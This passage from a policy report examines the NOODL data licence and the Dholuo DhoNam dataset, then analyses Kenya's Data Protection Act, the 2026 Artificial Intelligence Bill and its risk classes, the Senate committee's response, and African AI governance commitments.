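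Okorie and Omino use a story to reject the non-commercial option: two Kenyans with a crop-image dataset need an income once their start-up grant runs out. But an owner who forbids commercial use by the public can still sell permission to individual companies, and could also give it to African start-ups for free. NOODL's advantage is that it does this automatically, in one document, for people who have no lawyer.

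### Who has used it

In 2025, the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, at Maseno University in western Kenya, became the first community to apply NOODL. It worked with the Mozilla Foundation, which wanted to test alternatives to CC0 for its speech collections. Lilian Wanzare led the project. Maseno University explained that communities with a history of exploitation may see little reason to give their data to foreign technology companies for nothing in return. According to Tarkowski, the people who helped create the dataset attended workshops, designed the terms for sharing it and chose NOODL themselves.

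The result is DhoNam, a set of recordings of native Dholuo speakers reading sentences aloud. Its page on Mozilla's data-sharing platform gives a release date of 20 December 2025 (Mozilla Data Collective, *DhoNam*, 2025).

At least three datasets were already using NOODL when Tarkowski described it as a licence applied to a single one. In *Mafoko*, Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues (2025) released about 25,000 entries from South African terminology lists under the licence. The lists came from government departments and universities, often as PDFs that software could not easily read. In January 2026 the Ugandan group Amara Hub released more than 350 clips of English-language radio from northern Uganda under the same licence. Mozilla Data Collective's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) describes the clips as being for research and non-commercial use, a limit Amara Hub set itself. The same page says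 the original audio still belongs to the broadcasters, so it is unclear how much Amara Hub had the right to license.

There is no public report of anyone paying money or providing any other benefit under NOODL. CIPIT and Tarkowski describe the duty without naming a user who has met it. The central promise of the licence is untested, but this is not proof of failure, since DhoNam is less than a year old.

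Most African datasets still carry standard licences. *Africa-relevant open datasets* (2025), a survey of 180 datasets by the German development agency GIZ, found that open licensing predominated. Even people close to NOODL have released their largest collections under a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025), which Okorie co-wrote, presents 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages, released under that licence. The team writes that it wanted openness, but that its choice "also underscores the shortcomings of standard licenses".

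Wanzare's later work may be a bigger problem for DhoNam. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of five Kenyan languages that includes 723 hours of Dholuo and again requires only attribution. Users have to fill in a request form but don't have to provide any benefit in return. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers another 120 hours of Dholuo under CC0, though volunteers had checked only 30 of them. Google's openly licensed WAXAL collection also includes Dholuo, according to *Introducing WAXAL*.

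The US company in the example would therefore have little reason to negotiate over DhoNam. Omino argued in her talk that Africa may lack the computing power to build models but has valuable data, which it can use as leverage. Data provides that leverage only if a company cannot get it elsewhere on easier terms. Dholuo speech data lost much of its leverage within months of DhoNam's release.

AfriVoices-KE also offers a different way to compensate speakers. The project, funded by the Gates Foundation, paid them 2,000 Kenyan shillings (about $16) for each hour of accepted recordings. They will get nothing more if a company makes large profits from the recordings, but their payment did not depend on a foreign company obeying a licence.

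### Is it still open?

Supporters of open data were among NOODL's early critics because they feared it would close off a shared resource. Tarkowski replies that NOODL is a standardised licence with the familiar credit and share-alike conditions, and that its extra duties serve fairness. Omino told Tarkowski that language communities want to share, but that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them".

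Both replies are good reasons to use the licence, but they don't make it open to everyone. Okorie and Omino define an open licence as one that grants permission without prior request. A user in Nairobi has that permission, but a user in New York must first contact the provider, find out what benefit it wants and deliver it, which is closer to an invitation to negotiate. It would be more accurate to call NOODL open within developing countries and conditional elsewhere.

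### Drawing the line between users

NOODL counts a country as developing unless the World Bank classifies it as high-income. The test has a precedent in an older Creative Commons licence, which Wind River's *Developing Nations 2.0* reproduces. The test is easy to check, but it gives some powerful companies the easier terms. As Tarkowski pointed out in April 2026, users in China owed no benefit in return, although China has some of the world's largest AI companies. If the World Bank reclassified China as high-income, a grace period in the licence would give users in China five more years on the easier terms.

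The test is also unclear for people and companies with ties to two places. Okorie and Omino write of users "in or from" Africa and developing nations, which would include a Kenyan student in Berlin. CIPIT's summary refers to someone who is both a citizen and a resident of a developing country, which would exclude the student, but it adds that the term may also cover others. Neither version makes clear how the test applies to a US company's Nairobi office.

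Lelapa AI, a South African laboratory that Marivate co-founded, argued for separating Africa from the rest of the world instead. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) introduces Lelapa's own licence, which leaves research unrestricted and allows commercial use by African entities. This deals with China, but it also excludes a start-up in Bolivia. Okorie and Omino say that geography is only one option and that some kinds of data may need different terms by sector. They do not propose a test based on a user's size or revenue. Such a test would fit their argument about computing power and money more closely, but it would be harder for a provider to check.

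### Who receives the benefit?

Omino said in her talk that NOODL ensures a benefit for the community when a large company negotiates. As CIPIT and Tarkowski describe the licence terms, the benefit goes to the dataset provider, which is whoever grants the rights and may be a university or a company. In the terms Omino later used at the Internet Governance Forum, the benefit goes by default to the data community, and the language community depends on the data community to pass something on.

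The drafters expect communities to decide together what to ask for, and Maseno's workshops show that this can happen. But Tarkowski notes that the licence does not require it. The workshop participants had worked on the dataset, and they had no mandate from the several million other speakers of Dholuo.

The drafters also offer an "African Dataset Creation Split Sheet", a form where contributors record what each did and agree on percentage shares at the start. It should prevent some disputes over credit and money. It cannot help speakers who did not contribute to the dataset when a company sells them products built on data in their language.

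### Compatibility and enforcement

Okorie and Omino concede that another licence complicates an already confusing choice. In *It's the NOODL License*, Okorie recalls a workshop exercise that showed many language researchers were using open licences without fully understanding them. The proposed solutions are better guidance, standard exchange conditions and tools that show which licences are compatible.

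Some licences are incompatible however good the guidance is. The Mafoko team had to leave a 100-entry robotics glossary under its original non-commercial, share-alike licence because that licence was incompatible with NOODL. A developer would face the same problem when merging DhoNam with the datasets of MakerereNLP, an East African language project, which carry a Creative Commons share-alike licence. The result would have to be released under both licences, and each forbids the other's terms. African developers are more likely than large companies to face this problem because they have less data and need to combine what they can find.

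Enforcement is harder still. Okorie and Omino admit that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, let alone take them to court. People can rarely tell from a finished speech model which recordings went into it. Okorie and Omino suggest that governments set and enforce a standard for AI developers who use other people's datasets, which would be regulation rather than licensing. Tarkowski thinks that NOODL needs a trusted institution to manage access for the community, and reports that the licence's creators also count on outreach. Explaining the terms might well persuade a university or a company with a reputation to protect to pay, but it would not persuade an anonymous downloader.

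### Where the law already permits the use

Okorie and Omino take their definition of a licence from *Thomas v Sorrell*, a seventeenth-century English case, which says that a licence "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful". On that definition, if a copyright exception already makes a use lawful, the user needs no licence and can ignore its conditions. Okorie and Omino don't pursue this difficulty, and Omino does not appear to have said publicly what happens to NOODL in that situation.

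In the invented example, the US company could train its model under the data mining exceptions in Singapore or Japan, or argue at home that training is fair use. If either approach succeeded, copyright law would not require the company to provide any benefit in return. If Kenya's research exception covers data mining, the Nairobi university would only have to acknowledge the source.

The provider would still have some protection. An exception for mining doesn't usually allow a user to put the whole dataset back online, so the share-alike and location rules would still matter to anyone who wanted to republish it. Okorie and Omino say a data licence could also rest on contracts, confidentiality or technical locks. A company that accepted NOODL's terms to download DhoNam might be bound by them even where copyright required nothing, unless local law overrides such terms. But, as with JW300, the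 terms may not bind someone who gets a copy from a third party. A provider who wants to be sure of a benefit would have to control access and make each user agree before releasing the files, which would lose much of the ease of sharing that NOODL was meant to preserve.

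## Kenyan data protection, the AI Bill and Africa's part in global rules

Unlike a private licence such as NOODL, which applies only to people who accept or need it, a statute binds everyone within a country's jurisdiction. Kenya's main statute on the data that AI uses is the Data Protection Act of 2019. In 2026 a senator proposed a law on AI itself, but a Senate committee wants to shelve it.

### What the Data Protection Act requires

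The Act covers the collection, processing, storage and transfer of personal data, which means information about an identifiable person. A voice recording usually qualifies, but a list of Dholuo verbs does not. An organisation that trains AI on personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and must have collected the data for a specific purpose. People can ask to see their data, have it corrected or erased, and object to its use. If a computer alone makes an important decision about them, they can ask the organisation to reconsider it.

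The Act's regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, registers organisations that handle personal data and investigates complaints. It can order companies to change their practices and fine those that break the law.

*The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Latif, 2026), a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, argues that the Act fits machine learning poorly. Developers often train models on data collected for another purpose, and the models then produce inferences that nobody had in mind when the data was collected. Kenya's mobile lenders, for example, calculate credit scores from people's transactions, social networks and phone records. The Central Bank's 2022 rules for digital lenders acknowledge this kind of lending but do not regulate how software is used to make the decisions.

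CIPIT's 2023 policy brief recommended requiring explicit consent, which is stricter than the Act, since the Act accepts other legal grounds. The brief also recommended that anyone collecting data explain how they would eventually discard it. Discarding it completely would be hard, because deleting a recording does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

Omino goes further, calling for separate consent to training and community control over later uses. The Act doesn't help much with community control because it gives rights to individuals rather than language communities. Omino does not appear to have commented publicly on state surveillance or on the Data Commissioner's record.

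### Surveillance and enforcement across Africa

Her colleagues at CIPIT reported in 2023 that Zimbabwe, Tanzania, Angola and Mozambique had deployed surveillance technology, in some cases with facial recognition. Governments often cited national security and offered few safeguards. In the 2025 report, CIPIT added that security forces in Uganda and Zimbabwe often used facial recognition without judicial oversight, although its source was a 2022 digital rights report.

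CIPIT recommends that countries without data protection laws pass them and that the rest enforce theirs. Enforcing these laws is harder than passing them when the state conducts the surveillance, because the regulator must then act against the government that funds it.

By February 2025, 40 African countries had data protection laws, and CIPIT named Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa as the leaders in enforcement. The laws differ from country to country. The African Union intended its treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, the Malabo Convention, to provide common rules. Member states adopted it in 2014, but it came into force only in 2023, and CIPIT found that just 16 of the 55 members had ratified it. The African Union is now revising the text to deal with generative AI and predictive analytics.

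Both counts may be higher by now. CIPIT's footnote for the figure of 40 cites a United Nations update for 2024, so the figure was already a little old when CIPIT published it.

### The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026

Kenya launched a national AI strategy in March 2025 with three pillars: digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. In the strategy, the government acknowledges that Kenya has no dedicated AI law and expects regulation to develop gradually, according to the consultancy EY (2026). In November 2025 the government began work on a national policy for AI and emerging technologies.

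Senator Karen Nyamu put forward her Artificial Intelligence Bill without waiting for the policy. The bill appeared on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading on 2 April. The courts were also adding to the pressure for legislation. According to the news site iAfrica, the High Court had issued an order earlier in February on a petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality.

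The Bill would create an independent AI Commissioner. The President would nominate the Commissioner from a shortlist and make the appointment with Parliament's approval. The Commissioner could inspect premises and systems, demand information, summon witnesses and impose fines. The office would also sort AI systems into four risk classes, described in the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026).

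| Risk class | Systems covered | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Those that pose severe threats | Deployment is a crime unless regulations allow it |
| High | Those used in critical sectors, including health care, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration | Risk and human rights assessments before deployment, and an entry in a public register |
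| Limited | Those with moderate risks | General duties, such as disclosing what the system does |
| Minimal | Those with negligible risks | The same general duties |

These rules could require a lot from a small developer of a tool like Nuru, which diagnoses cassava disease from a phone. Because the tool is for agriculture, it would apparently count as high-risk. The developer would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights before releasing it, and be able to explain how it reaches a diagnosis. According to Latif, the developer would also have to keep records of the training data for five years and report to the Commissioner every year. If the tool threatened the jobs of agricultural advisers, the developer would have to assess that effect and help with retraining.

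Anyone who deployed the tool without the risk assessment could face a fine of up to five million shillings, two years in prison, or both. Company directors who knew of the offence and failed to take proper care would also be guilty. Less serious offences, such as failing to disclose how a system works, would carry penalties of up to one million shillings and six months in prison.

The developer could also apply to a regulatory sandbox, where developers test products under the Commissioner's supervision. Systems that address national needs would get priority, so a crop tool should have a good chance of getting in. But breaking the sandbox's conditions would carry the same maximum penalty as skipping the assessment, which might deter the inexperienced developers who would benefit most from supervision.

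### The Senate committee's response

In October 2026 the Senate's technology committee rejected the Bill because it considered the penalties too harsh and the compliance rules too heavy for a young industry. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, finds the concern reasonable because most Kenyan AI companies are start-ups that adapt open-source tools and have little money for lawyers. Ngugi also mentions fines linked to turnover and a separate AI Authority that would run the sandboxes. Neither appears in the Senate's digest, where the Commissioner runs the sandboxes.

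Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the Bill and that AI legislation wait for a national policy. The full Senate does not appear to have voted, so the Bill is formally still before the Senate, but it is unlikely to pass as drafted.

### CIPIT's objections

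CIPIT published a commentary on the Bill before the committee's decision. It does not identify Omino as its author, and she does not appear to have taken a public position on the Bill, so the commentary's arguments are the centre's.

CIPIT welcomes the Bill's attention to human rights. Kenya had scored only 8.79 out of 100 on the Global Index on Responsible AI in 2024, and 6.03 on the part about human rights. But CIPIT argues that the Bill came too early, because a finished national policy should have supplied its aims and principles. The committee later gave much the same reason, though there is no sign that it took the idea from CIPIT. There is a decent case for waiting, since a policy could settle which uses of AI worry Kenyans most before anyone writes criminal offences. The drawback is that lenders and hospitals will meanwhile go on using AI under laws that Parliament wrote for other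 purposes.

CIPIT also objects that the Bill has no clear criteria for its risk classes. A minister would set the detailed criteria later by regulation, in consultation with the Commissioner, so a developer could not tell from the Bill alone exactly what it required. The list of critical sectors gives some guidance, but it is so broad that a chatbot quoting maize prices and a system deciding who gets a hospital bed would both start out as high-risk. Better criteria would be based on what a system decides and how badly a mistake could hurt someone.

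CIPIT is less convincing when it objects that the Bill treats harm too narrowly by concentrating on synthetic media, such as deepfakes, which are one product of generative AI. The offences CIPIT lists include failing to assess high-risk systems and misusing AI in the public sector. The Bill would also punish breaches of the Commissioner's ethical guidelines that lead to discrimination.

A more serious omission, according to Latif, is that the Bill gives victims no right to sue for damages, even though most of the harm that AI does is not criminal. Suppose a bank's software rejects a borrower because of a postal address that correlates with race and income. The borrower could demand an explanation under the Bill, but any penalty would depend on the Commissioner, and the borrower would receive no compensation.

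CIPIT's last main objection is that the new office might duplicate the work of the Data Protection Commissioner's office. Both would have authority over a lender that scores people from their phone records, for instance. Latif adds that the Central Bank and the communications, insurance and capital markets regulators already have some responsibility for AI in their own sectors. The Bill would let the AI Commissioner delegate powers to other regulators and would give the data protection office a seat on an advisory committee, but the Bill has no procedure for settling disagreements between the regulators.

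Making the data protection office solely responsible for AI would avoid some of these problems and probably cost less. But the office specialises in personal data, and AI can cause harm without using any. For example, a farmer could lose a harvest because an app misdiagnosed a cassava disease.

### A more favourable view, and the argument over fines

Joseph Onyango, a professor at Strathmore's business school, judged the Bill much more favourably. In the policy brief *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, Onyango (2026) compared the Bill with nine international standards, including the European Union's AI Act and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Onyango reported strong alignment across ten areas of governance and praised the Commissioner's independence and the rules on job losses.

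The disagreement with CIPIT is partly about what to measure. A bill can closely resemble the European law and still suit Kenya badly, because Kenyan companies mostly adapt models that others have built. Onyango's brief has less on how Kenyans use AI, which is the gap CIPIT complains of. It also describes the Bill as Africa's first binding AI law, although Parliament had not passed it.

Onyango wanted Parliament to make seven amendments and then pass the Bill. The brief warns that a complete redraft would take at least 18 to 24 months and that the political support might not last. The committee's decision suggests that the support was already weaker than Onyango believed.

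The committee thought a fine of five million shillings (about $38,000) was too high, while Onyango thought it was far too low for a multinational. Onyango describes it as less than an hour's revenue for the largest AI companies. That is a considerable understatement, since a company with $400 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about three seconds.

Both have a point, because a fixed maximum fine that could close a Nairobi start-up is negligible for a company of that size. Onyango proposes fines of at least 2% of a company's Kenyan revenue or global turnover, whichever is higher, with a separate cap for small businesses and public bodies. In practice the 2% would apply to global turnover, which can't be lower than Kenyan revenue. The separate cap would address the committee's worry about fines, but a small developer might be more afraid of prison, and Onyango's proposal covers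 only fines.

Two other proposed amendments relate to CIPIT's work. Onyango wants independent, accredited auditors to check high-risk systems, because otherwise a regulator appointed by the government would assess the government's own AI. Onyango also points out that the Bill ignores Kenya's more than 44 languages, and proposes that AI systems be required to perform fairly across Swahili, English and county languages.

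The language rule would address a real problem, since speech systems often work worse for speakers of smaller languages. But developers can only test a system in a language if they have recordings or text in it. They could do this for Dholuo, whereas for many smaller languages someone would first have to collect the data. Unless the state paid for that, the rule might lead companies to leave those languages out.

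### Foreign models and data sovereignty

*Why gaps in AI Bill could expose Kenya to data exploitation risks*, a newspaper article in Mwanaspoti, reports that some unnamed analysts think the Bill neglects data sovereignty. Latif makes a closely related criticism, that the Bill addresses what AI does to individuals but not "what it does to a country".

Latif's main example is a Kenyan hospital that uses a diagnostic tool. A US company may have trained the underlying model, a cloud provider in the Netherlands may host it, and a Kenyan company may adapt it for the hospital. The Bill requires the Kenyan company to assess the tool and answer for its errors. It places no duties on the US company, even though that company chose the training data, which largely determines which patients the tool works for. Latif calls the lack of rules for such general-purpose models the Bill's biggest structural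 gap.

The Bill would also require developers to keep records of their training data, but would not require the data to be accurate or representative. The minister could make regulations on dataset diversity, data sharing and "localization", which might mean storing data in Kenya. The Bill therefore allows rules on data sovereignty but does not require them.

Latif and Onyango want Kenya to regulate foreign providers whose systems affect people in the country. The European Union does this by making compliance a condition of selling there, and a South Korean law that came into force in January 2026 covers foreign companies with Korean users. Kenya could easily copy the wording of these laws, but its market is much smaller, and a company that found compliance too expensive might withdraw. Kenya would have more influence if several African countries made the same demand.

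### What African states have agreed to do

At least 46 African governments had adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics by 2023, though CIPIT noted that many had yet to adapt it to local conditions. Regional statements were also issued in Windhoek in 2022 and Nairobi in 2024.

The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, under which states should put human dignity and inclusion first, invest in infrastructure and skills, and share expertise. The strategy is a policy rather than a treaty, so it does not legally bind states.

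The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which had 54 signatories at a summit in Kigali in April 2025, is more specific. According to CIPIT, it includes commitments to:

- train AI specialists and set up an African scientific panel on AI's social and economic effects
- support national AI policies that fit the continental strategy, and share what works
- favour African suppliers when buying AI
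- create an Africa AI Council and a fund for infrastructure and innovation

CIPIT gives the size of the fund as $60 million, but the Declaration's figure is $60 billion, which is sixty times the planned cost of the Microsoft and G42 data centre in Kenya. Donors and governments could plausibly raise $60 million, so CIPIT's figure makes the promise look easier to keep.

CIPIT doubts that states will carry out these plans. It points to weak enforcement, poor regional coordination, a shortage of skilled people and large differences in what national regulators can do. Most members had still not ratified the Malabo Convention more than a decade after adopting it, which supports CIPIT's doubts. CIPIT still treats the strategies and declarations as a foundation for later legislation. In 2025, it noted that no African country had yet passed an AI act.

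### Omino on bargaining power

Omino's public remarks on international rules are mostly about data. At the Internet Governance Forum, she wanted language communities, African developers and the users of their data to take part in the discussions. Her complaint that data sharing leaves communities out of the decisions could also apply to states that adopt AI rules drafted elsewhere, but she was not talking about states. She does not appear to have said which governments or officials should represent Africa in global AI negotiations.

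She has been clearer that bargaining power could come from Africa's data and from African funding for datasets and models. But data gives little bargaining power when a company can get it elsewhere, as with the Dholuo recordings. The same problem would arise with languages that cross borders. If Kenya demanded a benefit for Swahili data and Tanzania did not, companies would collect it in Tanzania.

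Trade agreements, the subject of much of Omino's research, could weaken Kenya's position further, because they outlast the government that signs them. For example, a strict copyright clause in a US-Kenya agreement could prevent Kenya from later adopting the data-mining exception that CIPIT's researchers recommended.

Modern trade agreements often have digital chapters too, and some restrict laws that require companies to store data locally or disclose source code. If Kenya accepted such terms, it would be less free to write rules on data sovereignty, and a future AI commissioner might find it harder to inspect a foreign company's system. Omino does not appear to have said publicly what Kenya should demand on AI in trade talks.
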